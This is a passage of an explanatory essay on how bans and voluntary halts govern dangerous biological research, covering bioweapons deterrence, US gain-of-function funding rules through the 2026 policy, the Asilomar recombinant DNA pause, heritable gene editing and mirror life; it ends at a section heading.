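Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported in January 2003 that thirty vials of plague bacteria were missing. After a federal investigation, prosecutors charged him with 69 offences, but not with making a weapon. The jury acquitted him of lying about the vials but convicted him of sending samples to Tanzania without the right licence and of fraud over research contracts. He received a two-year sentence. The authorities could reach Butler easily because he worked openly and had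 reported the missing vials himself.

Scientists who work for a state are much less likely to be punished. Wouter Basson, who ran South Africa's Project Coast, stood trial for murder, drug offences and fraud, and a judge acquitted him in April 2002. There is no public record of Russia prosecuting anyone for the work at Biopreparat, but Russia did put Vil Mirzayanov on trial for disclosing the Novichok agents. After the Second World War, American officials gave Japanese scientists who had experimented on prisoners immunity in return for their results.

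In 2017 the members of the International Criminal Court adopted an amendment that makes using biological weapons a war crime. It applies only to states that accept it, and it does not cover research or development. Scientists can also face penalties outside weapons law, such as losing public grants, and a Chinese court sentenced one to prison for editing the genes of human embryos.

### When punishment deters

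A simple condition shows how likely punishment has to be. Let G be what a violator expects to gain, C the cost of the punishment and P the chance of receiving it. The threat deters a calculating violator only if:

G < P × C

A violator is punished only if someone detects the work, someone shows who is responsible and that the work breaks the rule (attribution), and those with the power to punish are willing to act. The probability of punishment, P, is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. With illustrative values of 0.5 for detection, 0.5 for attribution and 0.2 for willingness, P is 0.05. At that probability, the threat of punishment deters a violator only if the loss it would suffer is more than twenty times what it hopes to gain.

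Doubling the chance of detection, attribution or willingness to punish would double P, the overall chance that a violator is punished, but willingness is the lowest of the three and so could rise the most. Perfect detection and attribution would raise P only to 20 per cent, because four out of five proven violators would still go unpunished. Punishing every proven violator, with no better detection or attribution, would raise it to 25 per cent. In Syria, detection and attribution were both good, and the main obstacle to punishment was that Russia protected the government.

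For secret research, the chances of detection and attribution are probably much lower. If they were 0.1 and 0.25, and the chance that other states were willing to punish was still 0.2, the overall chance of punishment would be 0.5 per cent. To deter a violation, the punishment would then have to be 200 times as large as the gain. Few governments could impose that on a small country, let alone a permanent member of the Security Council.

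Harsher penalties are not an easy substitute, because sanctions also harm the countries that impose them, which makes them less willing to act. In the 1990s the American and British governments stopped pressing Russia about its military laboratories, partly because they wanted other things from Yeltsin.

False accusations weaken deterrence too. If an innocent state has a 2 per cent chance of the same punishment, obeying the ban lowers the risk only from 5 per cent to 2. With that 3-point difference, the punishment has to be about thirty-three times as large as the gain from breaking the ban, instead of twenty times, to deter a state. A government that expects its rivals to accuse it whatever it does has less reason to comply.

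## National funding bans and the case of gain-of-function research

A government has far more power over scientists at home than over another state. It can imprison them for working on weapons, but for research with no hostile purpose it usually relies on milder measures, such as ending funding, requiring a licence or restricting what the scientists publish.

Cutting off funding is quick because it requires no new statute and no proof in court. It can also be powerful, since the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has a budget of more than $47 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026). But a funding ban affects only people who want the money.

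A licensing law can bind private laboratories as well. The main American example, the Federal Select Agent Program, covers the possession, use and transfer of certain dangerous germs and toxins, but does not cover experiments on anything else. Outside that programme, no general federal law on laboratory safety and security carries enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Controls on publication apply only after scientists have their results.

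Governments have tried all of these measures on gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of this research is uncontroversial, such as engineering bacteria to make human insulin. The dispute is about experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous.

### The bird flu papers and the Dutch export licence

In 2011 it emerged that two laboratories had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people. The teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so in nature. NIH had helped fund both projects.

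That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the methods. The recommendation was not binding. A presidential directive of 1985 keeps fundamental research open unless the government classifies it, and the government had not classified these experiments. The board wanted the full details shared privately with scientists who had a good reason to see them, but no system existed for choosing those scientists. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

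The Dutch government had a stronger tool in export control. European Union law requires a licence to export certain dual-use goods and the technology behind them, and the government held that sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal was an export. Fouchier first said he would publish without a licence, then applied for one under protest. The government granted it in April 2012.

Erasmus then went to court to argue that it had never needed a licence. The European rules exempt basic scientific research and information that is already public. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled that neither exemption applied, because the project had a practical aim and its results went beyond what others had published. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set that ruling aside without deciding whether virologists need permission to publish, because Erasmus already had its licence and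 so had nothing left to gain from the case.

The Haarlem ruling made it awkward for scientists to defend their research by its practical benefits. Fouchier had defended his work partly as useful for spotting dangerous strains and preparing vaccines, and the court denied him the exemption for basic research because the work had a practical aim.

### The pause of 2014 to 2017 and the rules that followed

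In October 2014, after safety lapses with anthrax and smallpox at federal laboratories, the White House halted new funding for some gain-of-function experiments. The pause covered work reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that had already caused deadly outbreaks. The government asked scientists with existing grants to stop such work voluntarily.

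NIH applied the pause to about twenty projects and later let roughly half of them continue. Some of the exempted work adapted the MERS virus to mice, which it does not normally infect. That gave the virus a new ability, but it also let laboratories test treatments in a cheap animal.

NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017 and added an extra review for grants to make viruses more dangerous, The Verge reported in *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). A panel in the Department of Health and Human Services would examine proposals likely to create or use an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen". The funding agency decided which proposals to send to the panel, and the rules did not cover surveillance or vaccine production.

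The panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged, according to the magazine Reason (2025). The experiments included new bird flu work by Kawaoka and Fouchier, which the government approved without announcing it. Few scientists may have proposed anything so dangerous, or NIH may have seldom referred such proposals. Outsiders could not tell which, because they did not see the proposals that NIH did not refer.

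In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, which combined the review of enhanced pathogens with older rules on dual-use research. It was due to take effect a year later, and universities prepared for it. Reason points out that the policy still left funding agencies to decide which experiments needed the tougher scrutiny.

### The executive order of May 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order directed agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order also called for a strategy on research that receives no federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

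Two days later NIH stopped accepting applications for such work. On 18 June it announced that it would terminate the foreign projects and suspend the rest, including unfunded collaborations, according to the University of Maine, which quotes the notice. Grant holders had twelve days, until 30 June, to search all their NIH-funded work for projects that met the definition and report back, according to the training provider CITI Program.

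Press reports that summer described dozens of suspended projects, some of them on tuberculosis. A year later, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, confirmed that all the flagged research was still paused, but did not give the number of projects or their subjects. There is also no public count of how many projects moved abroad or found private money, so nobody can say how much of the research the pauses prevented and how much they relocated.

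The order allowed 120 days for a replacement policy. The government took 441.

### What the 2026 policy forbids

The new rules are in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an epidemic that overwhelms hospitals or a serious loss of farm trade. The outcomes are:

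- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image molecules
- weakening immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
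- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Most of these come from a 2004 American report on dual-use biology, according to Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against such experiments for more than a decade. The larger change is that the new policy covers any microbe or toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment, whereas earlier American rules on dual-use research relied mainly on lists of pathogens.

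The policy also differs from the Biological Weapons Convention, under which holding a biological agent can be lawful or unlawful depending on the purpose. An experiment is ineligible for federal money if its likely result is on the list, whatever the researcher's intentions. Officials therefore have to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done, rather than judge motives.

| Type of research | Federal funding |
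|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Banned |
| Research that could potentially become dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed if reviewers find that it does not meet the definition |
| Any life sciences research involving a country, institution or person "of concern" | Banned |
| Potentially threatening research in other countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after a risk assessment |

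The rule on entities of concern applies whether or not the research is dangerous. The U.S. Government defines life sciences research to include all of biology, so the ban would cover a harmless study of fish genes in a listed country. American officials had 120 days to draw up the list. For other countries, the head of the funding agency judges whether local oversight is good enough.

Work done only on computers remains eligible for federal money unless an entity of concern takes part. A scientist may build a model that designs new viruses and use it to design one, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the organism. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will set up a group to monitor work that combines biology with artificial intelligence.

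One practical reason to draw the line there is that making an organism takes a laboratory and supplies, while a design is only a file. But the same policy is also meant to prevent an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that is harmful if it spreads, and a file spreads more easily than a germ kept in a locked freezer.

### Review, certification and penalties

Before applying for money, scientists must check their own projects and state in writing whether the work meets either gain-of-function definition. If it might, they and a committee of at least five experts at their institution weigh its risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the work from falling under the ban. A designated official at the institution then certifies the application under penalty of law.

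The proposal next goes to a single review body for the whole government, which has 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 days for emergencies and national security matters. Its members are to include specialists in microbiology, ethics, biosafety and law enforcement. The policy calls this body an "independent third party", although the funding agencies establish it and make the final decision. *Reason* argues that full independence from the department that pays for the research would require an act of Congress.

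The new body has one clear advantage over the 2017 panel in that it does not have to wait for an agency to refer a case. Each year it can audit up to a quarter of the negative statements, picked at random. A scientist who wrongly declares a project harmless would still have at least a three in four chance of escaping this audit, and even if the project were picked, the auditor might not spot the problem from the paperwork.

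If a project unexpectedly produces a forbidden result, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognise or report the result, both the scientist and the institution can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. A deliberately false statement carries the same maximum funding penalty, but might also lead to prosecution.

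Funding agreements must also state that compliance affects the government's decision to pay. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a law firm analysis published on Mondaq, warns that this could expose institutions to claims under the False Claims Act. That law lets the government recover up to three times its losses from people who obtain money by deception. It also lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. A laboratory technician could therefore profit from exposing a false certificate, whereas the Soviet scientists who exposed violations had to defect.

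### The missing guidance

Much of this system depends on instructions from the agencies. The policy gives two deadlines for these instructions, 180 days in its introduction and 120 days in its implementation section. NIH has adopted the shorter deadline, which fell on 17 November 2026 if counted from the policy's date.

No agency appears to have published guidance by early December. The law firm Jones Day (2026) described the policy in a newsletter on the day of the deadline and mentioned no guidance. An agency may have issued some that attracted little notice, but that seems unlikely because thousands of universities would need it.

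The delay prolongs the May 2025 suspension, which continues until both the guidance and the review body exist. If neither is in place, the temporary halt has lasted about nineteen months. It covers projects that the new policy would probably allow after review.

### Private money and foreign laboratories

The U.S. Government admits in the policy's first footnote that stopping all such research would require further legislation. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, and warned that it may otherwise find it harder to get federal money later. A university that takes federal money must report dangerous work paid for by others, but the policy does not order it to stop that work.

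This gap became visible in October 2022, when Boston University scientists reported making a hybrid of two strains of the Covid virus. An NIH official complained that the agency should have been told about the experiments in advance. The university replied that it had paid for them itself and that local reviewers had approved them.

Congress has not extended the funding ban to private money. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill before Congress in 2025, would have made the ban stricter by creating an independent board, but the Congressional Research Service describes that board as reviewing proposals for federal funding.

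American rules have even less influence over foreign laboratories with other funders. The Dutch government could keep funding research in Rotterdam after NIH stopped. Ending a grant also ends the funder's right to ask for reports, although that right was of limited use with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which did not hand over the laboratory notebooks that NIH requested.

### Scientists as judges of their own work

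NIH's grant for the Wuhan work also shows what can go wrong when researchers classify their own projects. The grant went to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, which passed part of it to the Wuhan institute to study bat coronaviruses. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the experiments fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that they did not, because nobody had shown that these viruses infected people. NIH agreed, on condition that EcoHealth report at once if an altered virus grew much better than the original.

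NIH later accused EcoHealth of failing to report a relevant result promptly, which EcoHealth denied. In January 2025, after a longer dispute over EcoHealth's supervision of the work, the government barred it from federal funding for five years. NIH has said that the viruses in these experiments were too different from the Covid virus to have become it. But NIH had relied on EcoHealth both to interpret the rule and to notice when it applied.

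Starting with the scientists makes sense because they know most about what their experiments might produce. Wain-Hobson praises the 2026 policy for putting responsibility on them instead of on programme officers who are "constantly catching up on the advancing science". But the scientists also want the grant, and the required statement mainly makes it harder for them to plead ignorance afterwards.

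The wording also makes it hard to classify research honestly. The U.S. Government does not define "substantial risk", but it defines research that "has the potential" for an outcome as work in which experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Suppose a scientist thinks an experiment has a 10 per cent chance of making a germ more transmissible, with serious consequences if it escaped. That chance is not trivial, so the project needs a review, but it is unclear whether the risk is "substantial", which would rule out federal funding altogether.

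RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective, published criteria for applying the definition. Some people who want tighter regulation also fear that the vague wording will make the rules more confusing, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

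### The effect on permitted research

Vague rules with heavy penalties can discourage work that nobody meant to ban. Suppose a laboratory receives a million dollars a year in federal money, and its head sees a 5 per cent chance that officials will later reject her classification of the work and cut off that money for the full five years. Her expected loss is 5 per cent of five million dollars, or 250,000 dollars. She can avoid this risk by choosing another subject, and her university may push her to do so because officials may treat her violation as its own.

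ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's page on the policy, says the government does not intend to impede basic or applied research and that work on medical countermeasures may continue. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* she thought the purpose was to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. Wain-Hobson replies that NIH would have no reason to want that. He is probably right about the motive, but the laboratory head in the example would switch research topics whatever the government intended.

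Nobody has yet measured how much work scientists have dropped. Measuring this would be difficult because proposals that scientists decide not to write leave no record. The suspension would also make it hard to separate the policy's effect from that of the earlier halt.

### The case for the ban and the case against

Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that scientific leaders had for years promoted these experiments as a way to prevent pandemics. In the passage that Wain-Hobson quotes, he recalled that the physicist Enrico Fermi calculated the danger to Chicago before starting the first nuclear chain reaction there in 1942. He argued that federally funded biologists should take the same care. The comparison supports his point about responsibility, since the neighbours bear the risk in both cases, but it is less useful as a guide to method because virologists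 have no equation for the chance of an escape and a pandemic.

Wain-Hobson makes the stronger scientific case. He supports research on dangerous natural viruses, which are already killing people, and objects only to making new ones. He argues that the 2011 experimenters could have used a harmless strain to test whether bird flu can become transmissible, which would have made the same point more safely. He also challenges his opponents to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that came from dangerous gain-of-function research.

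Ian Lipkin, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, and Baruch Fischhoff, who studies risk at Carnegie Mellon, made the critics' case in the *Baltimore Sun* in August 2026. They argued that learning how genetic changes make microbes more or less virulent is essential for detecting, preventing and treating pandemic diseases. They said American scientists already had to show great benefits and submit to a rigorous review, and that people in the laboratory have a strong personal reason to be careful. They also warned that the damage would be hard to reverse. "Once labs close, the science dies", Wain-Hobson quotes them as writing. They said staff would leave, specimens would perish and skills would disappear while new outbreaks kept coming.

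The two sides clashed again that November, when Bhattacharya asked *Nature* to investigate a 2020 paper Lipkin had co-written on the origin of Covid, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

The critics' claim about rigorous review is weak because the 2017 panel saw so few experiments. Scientists do have a personal incentive to prevent a pandemic, but it is incomplete because each would bear only a small part of the harm. The critics' warning about lost skills is stronger, especially while the suspension has no end date. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology offered the practical alternative of spending more on safe facilities and training. That would reduce accidents, but it would not stop someone from misusing a published result.

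Wain-Hobson accuses Lipkin and Fischhoff of confusing ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind. The policy's wording makes the two easy to confuse. In 2020, for example, laboratories tested Covid vaccines using coronaviruses adapted to mice. This is a fair answer to his challenge if such viruses count as dangerous. The list of seven outcomes includes changing which species a virus infects, so federal funding for a similar project depends on whether reviewers think the altered virus could do serious harm outside the laboratory.

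## When scientists themselves call for a halt

The American government ordered the gain-of-function pauses of 2014 and 2025, but scientists sometimes call a halt themselves. In 1974 leading biologists asked for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and researchers resumed most of this work within a year. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers stopped their experiments on making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible, and that pause lasted about a year. Since 2015 leading scientists have urged their colleagues not to create babies with edited genes, but a Chinese researcher did so in 2018. In 2024 a group of leading scientists asked the world not to create mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which nobody can make yet.

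### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, telephoned him to object because he feared that the virus's genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium used in laboratories everywhere and also found in the human gut. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Berg consulted other colleagues and put off the part of the work that worried them. Donald Fredrickson directed NIH when it later wrote rules for the field, so he was partly judging a process he had taken part in.

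By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made DNA much easier to cut and join, and laboratories were asking one another for materials. Some scientists wanted them for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalls in Time's *Doomsday*. Scientists at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

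The committee responded with a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), whose eleven signatories asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to produce toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories asked only for careful thought before experiments with other animal DNA, and requested no limits on other biological research. They admitted acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The pause would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them, and an international meeting would review the subject early the next year.

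The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had pioneered the technique, so some of them were restricting their own work. Anyone with a good microbiology laboratory and the right materials could have ignored their call. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause "universally observed". That is plausible for open science, because the field was small and nobody could have published a forbidden experiment without admitting to it. But nobody inspected laboratories, and an earlier voluntary arrangement had worked less well. NIH had shared some hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed a promise to take precautions, and Fredrickson reports that a number of them broke it.

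About 150 scientists from thirteen countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, with sixteen journalists watching. They disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause without the strict rules that one working group proposed. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that they could be liable for accidents and that the government would want a say. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to reach an agreement of their own. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and on the last morning only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen.

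The final version of *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) replaced the pause with four levels of precaution, matched to the estimated risk. Low-risk work needed little more than ordinary good practice, while the riskiest needed air locks, filtered exhaust air and showers at the exit. Scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. A few kinds of experiment remained off limits, including work with DNA from highly dangerous germs.

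The voluntary pause had lasted seven months. The day after the meeting, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, and NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976. Congress considered several bills but passed none. NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules, so compliance was soon no longer purely voluntary. NIH did not relax the restrictions substantially until the end of 1978, after experience had suggested that the dangers were small.

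The pause was easy to keep because it was short and narrow, and because scientists knew when they would reconsider it. It could end quickly because the feared hazard had technical remedies, better containment and weaker bacteria, which let scientists do most of the experiments they had wanted to do.

Biological warfare was a large omission from the meeting. In *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War* (Jacobsen, 2026), Berg says the scientists did not discuss it, and his colleague David Baltimore says they believed "somewhat naively" that everyone was obeying the treaty. The Soviet Union was already rebuilding its weapons programme around genetic engineering, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025). Two of the five Soviet delegates on Fredrickson's list came from the institute directed by Yuri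 Ovchinnikov, who reportedly lobbied for the programme. At the end of the meeting, a Soviet spokesman told the others that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

### Heritable gene editing

Doctors can edit genes in a patient's blood or liver, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Heritable editing alters an egg, sperm or embryo, so the resulting child can pass the change on. CRISPR, a technique introduced in 2012, made both kinds of editing much cheaper and easier.

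In 2015 Berg and Baltimore joined other scientists and legal scholars in discouraging any attempt to use heritable editing in patients. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington, which Baltimore chaired, said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until scientists had settled the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement. Their request covered only pregnancies, so scientists could keep editing embryos in the laboratory. It had no end date, and the organisers did not say who would decide when society had agreed. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies said that trials might one day be acceptable for serious inherited diseases, under strict oversight.

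Many countries already had laws restricting heritable genome editing. A 1997 European treaty forbids deliberate changes to the genes of a person's descendants, and German law makes such changes a crime. Since 2015, the US Congress has used its yearly spending laws to stop the drug regulator from considering any trial of heritable editing. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* describes such editing simply as banned in the United States. In China, a 2003 health ministry rule barred fertility clinics from altering the genes of embryos for reproduction, but it carried no criminal penalty of its own.

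He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He said he had tried to make the girls, Lulu and Nana, resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Their father had the virus, but clinics already had a safe way to stop fathers from passing it on. A third edited child was born the next year.

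He was on unpaid leave from his university. Chinese investigators said that he had raised his own money, forged an ethics approval, and arranged for other people to take the fathers' blood tests, because Chinese rules barred men with HIV from fertility treatment. The investigators had some reason to present him as a lone offender, since that account spared the institutions around him. It also left out several American scientists whom he had told about his plans. At Asilomar, scientists had relied on their colleagues to notice a breach. Some of the Americans did object to He's plans in private, but none raised a public alarm.

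In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China then made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, under a law that took effect in March 2021. In 2024 its science ministry issued ethics guidelines that rule out clinical research on heritable editing. He Jiankui has served his sentence and still does gene-editing research, without government support, according to Foong (2025), in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a summary of a talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely.

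In March 2019 Berg and seventeen other scientists and ethicists asked governments to declare a moratorium, perhaps for five years at first, on using heritable genome editing to create children. In May 2025 three organisations of gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year moratorium (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). Their statement has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*.

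The organisations gave three reasons, according to ISCT (2025), the gene-therapy society that led the effort: there is too little evidence of safety, few patients need the technique, and there is no worldwide ethical agreement. The argument that few patients need it is strong for most couples, who can have their embryos tested and choose one without the disease, but it fails for the rare couples who can produce only affected embryos. The organisations' members have little to lose from a moratorium, because they mostly develop treatments for people who are already ill, and another scandal over edited babies could damage the reputation of those treatments.

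In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, said they wanted to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive said it had raised almost 30 million dollars and would first study whether the technique could be safe. That November the three organisations responded to reports of such commercial efforts by repeating their call and rejecting the claim that the technology is ready (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). Smith and Hunt also argued for the moratorium in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (August 2026). They want it to last until ethical, legal and international rules are in place, so ten years may be only a minimum.

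### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024) warned that mirror bacteria, built from mirror images of natural molecules, might escape the defences of people, animals and plants, because immune systems depend on recognising the shapes of molecules. They might also be safe from the natural enemies of ordinary bacteria, so they could spread widely and kill on an enormous scale. The paper's 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and researchers who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. Most had at first doubted the danger, and the group acknowledged that its analysis was uncertain.

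Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody permit or fund research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that mirror life is safe. They also wanted a halt to making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. But they asked for no new limits on individual mirror-image molecules, which could serve as long-lasting drugs, or on most research into artificial cells. They would also allow work on detection and defences, as long as it didn't involve building mirror bacteria.

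At present almost nobody could defy them. Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria might become possible in 10 to 30 years. James Smith, another author, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people put the cost of making mirror life at $500 million to $1 billion. The figure is rough, and Smith runs a fund devoted to the issue, but if it is about right, only a government or a very rich backer could pay. The price will probably fall as researchers improve permitted techniques for making artificial cells and mirror-image drugs.

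The discussion moved quickly after the warning. In February 2025, fifty years after the original Asilomar conference, about 300 people met at Asilomar, and mirror life was among their main subjects. They published 27 statements on biotechnology, but Cobb, who took part, explains that a statement needed support from only about a tenth of them. Scientists also planned meetings in Manchester and Singapore to test the paper's findings, according to *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*. By October 2025 a workshop on biosafety had also taken place, which Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025) discuss in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”*.

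The U.S. Government included mirror organisms in its July 2026 ban on federal funding by adding a footnote: "This includes creation of mirror organisms." The footnote mentions only organisms, but Adamala and colleagues also wanted to stop the creation of complete sets of components. A scientist who made such a set for drug research could argue that the footnote did not apply.

Wain-Hobson calls the footnote "excellent" but complains that scientists have seriously discussed the distant risk of mirror life while saying little about twenty years of dangerous virus experiments. One reason may be that a halt would make virologists give up grants and research programmes they already have, whereas almost nobody earns a living by making mirror bacteria.

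One objection to stopping so early is that predictions about an organism that does not exist may be wrong, and rules based on them could discourage useful chemistry. The line between useful and dangerous work is especially hard to draw for the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror-image drugs cheaply, but it would also be a central component of a mirror cell. Chemists in China have already made some parts of a mirror ribosome.

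The halt may also be difficult to end. After 1975, scientists could test recombinant bacteria under containment and relax the rules as they learned more. With mirror life, the most informative experiment would be to make the organism, which the halt forbids. Researchers can study how immune systems react to separate mirror molecules. This might show that the danger is smaller than they feared, but it could not settle how a living mirror bacterium would behave. That is a real drawback of the proposal, but waiting for proof would be worse, because nobody could reliably recall a mirror bacterium that had escaped, and Adamala and colleagues say other methods could provide most of the expected benefits.

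### Conditions for a voluntary halt

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Heritable editing, 2018 | Mirror life, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable laboratories | Yes, but the number was growing | No | Yes, none could do it yet |
| Little immediate profit | Yes, but two universities had sought a patent | Yes, though investors have arrived since | Yes |
| Available substitutes | Yes, other experiments and safer bacteria | Yes, for most couples | Yes, for most expected uses |
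| Halt called before careers and money depended on the work | Only partly | Yes | Yes, with a few exceptions |
| Outcome | No known breach in open science | Three known births | Not yet tested |

The number of capable laboratories matters because a halt can fail even if only one of them breaks it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a halt in a given year, independently of the others. With 10 laboratories, the chance that at least one breaks it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. With 200, it is about 87 per cent.

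Heritable editing met three of the four conditions in 2018, but the halt still failed. CRISPR was cheap and fertility clinics were common, so one ambitious scientist with his own money could break it. Substitutes such as ordinary fertility treatment did not deter him, because he wanted the fame of being first. The halt did restrain most other scientists, since only three edited children are publicly known, though that count would miss any edited in secret.

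The pause on recombinant DNA research was an exception, because the scientists who called for it already had careers in the field. A few weeks before Asilomar, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb argues that if this had come out in time, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich. The pause survived partly because it was short and the participants expected to resume their experiments. It would have met stronger commercial resistance if it had been called two years later, in 1976, when Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech.

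Mirror life fits the four conditions best, but it is also the weakest evidence that they work. Scientists cannot yet make a mirror bacterium, so they give up little by promising not to, and the absence of one does not show that they are keeping the promise. The promise will be tested when the cost falls enough for a single company or government to try. Adamala and colleagues therefore also want controls on the components, so that anyone who tried would still face several slow and expensive steps.

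## Whether bans reduce secret research

The scientists who want to prevent mirror life have published their reasons and hope to persuade their colleagues. A government that wants a biological weapon has usually heard the reasons against it already, and will go ahead in secret. Sceptics therefore doubt that a ban without inspections changes much. They argue that:

1. A ban without inspections rarely exposes anyone who breaks it.
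2. Breaking a ban costs nothing unless somebody finds out.
3. The only states that comply are therefore those that would have done without the weapons anyway.

The claim about exposure is largely true of the Biological Weapons Convention. Defectors, journalists, police and UN inspectors whose powers came from outside the Convention have exposed programmes, but no inspection or complaint under the Convention has. The claims about cost and compliance are harder to test, because nobody knows exactly how many states have had programmes.

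### Counts of programmes before and after 1975

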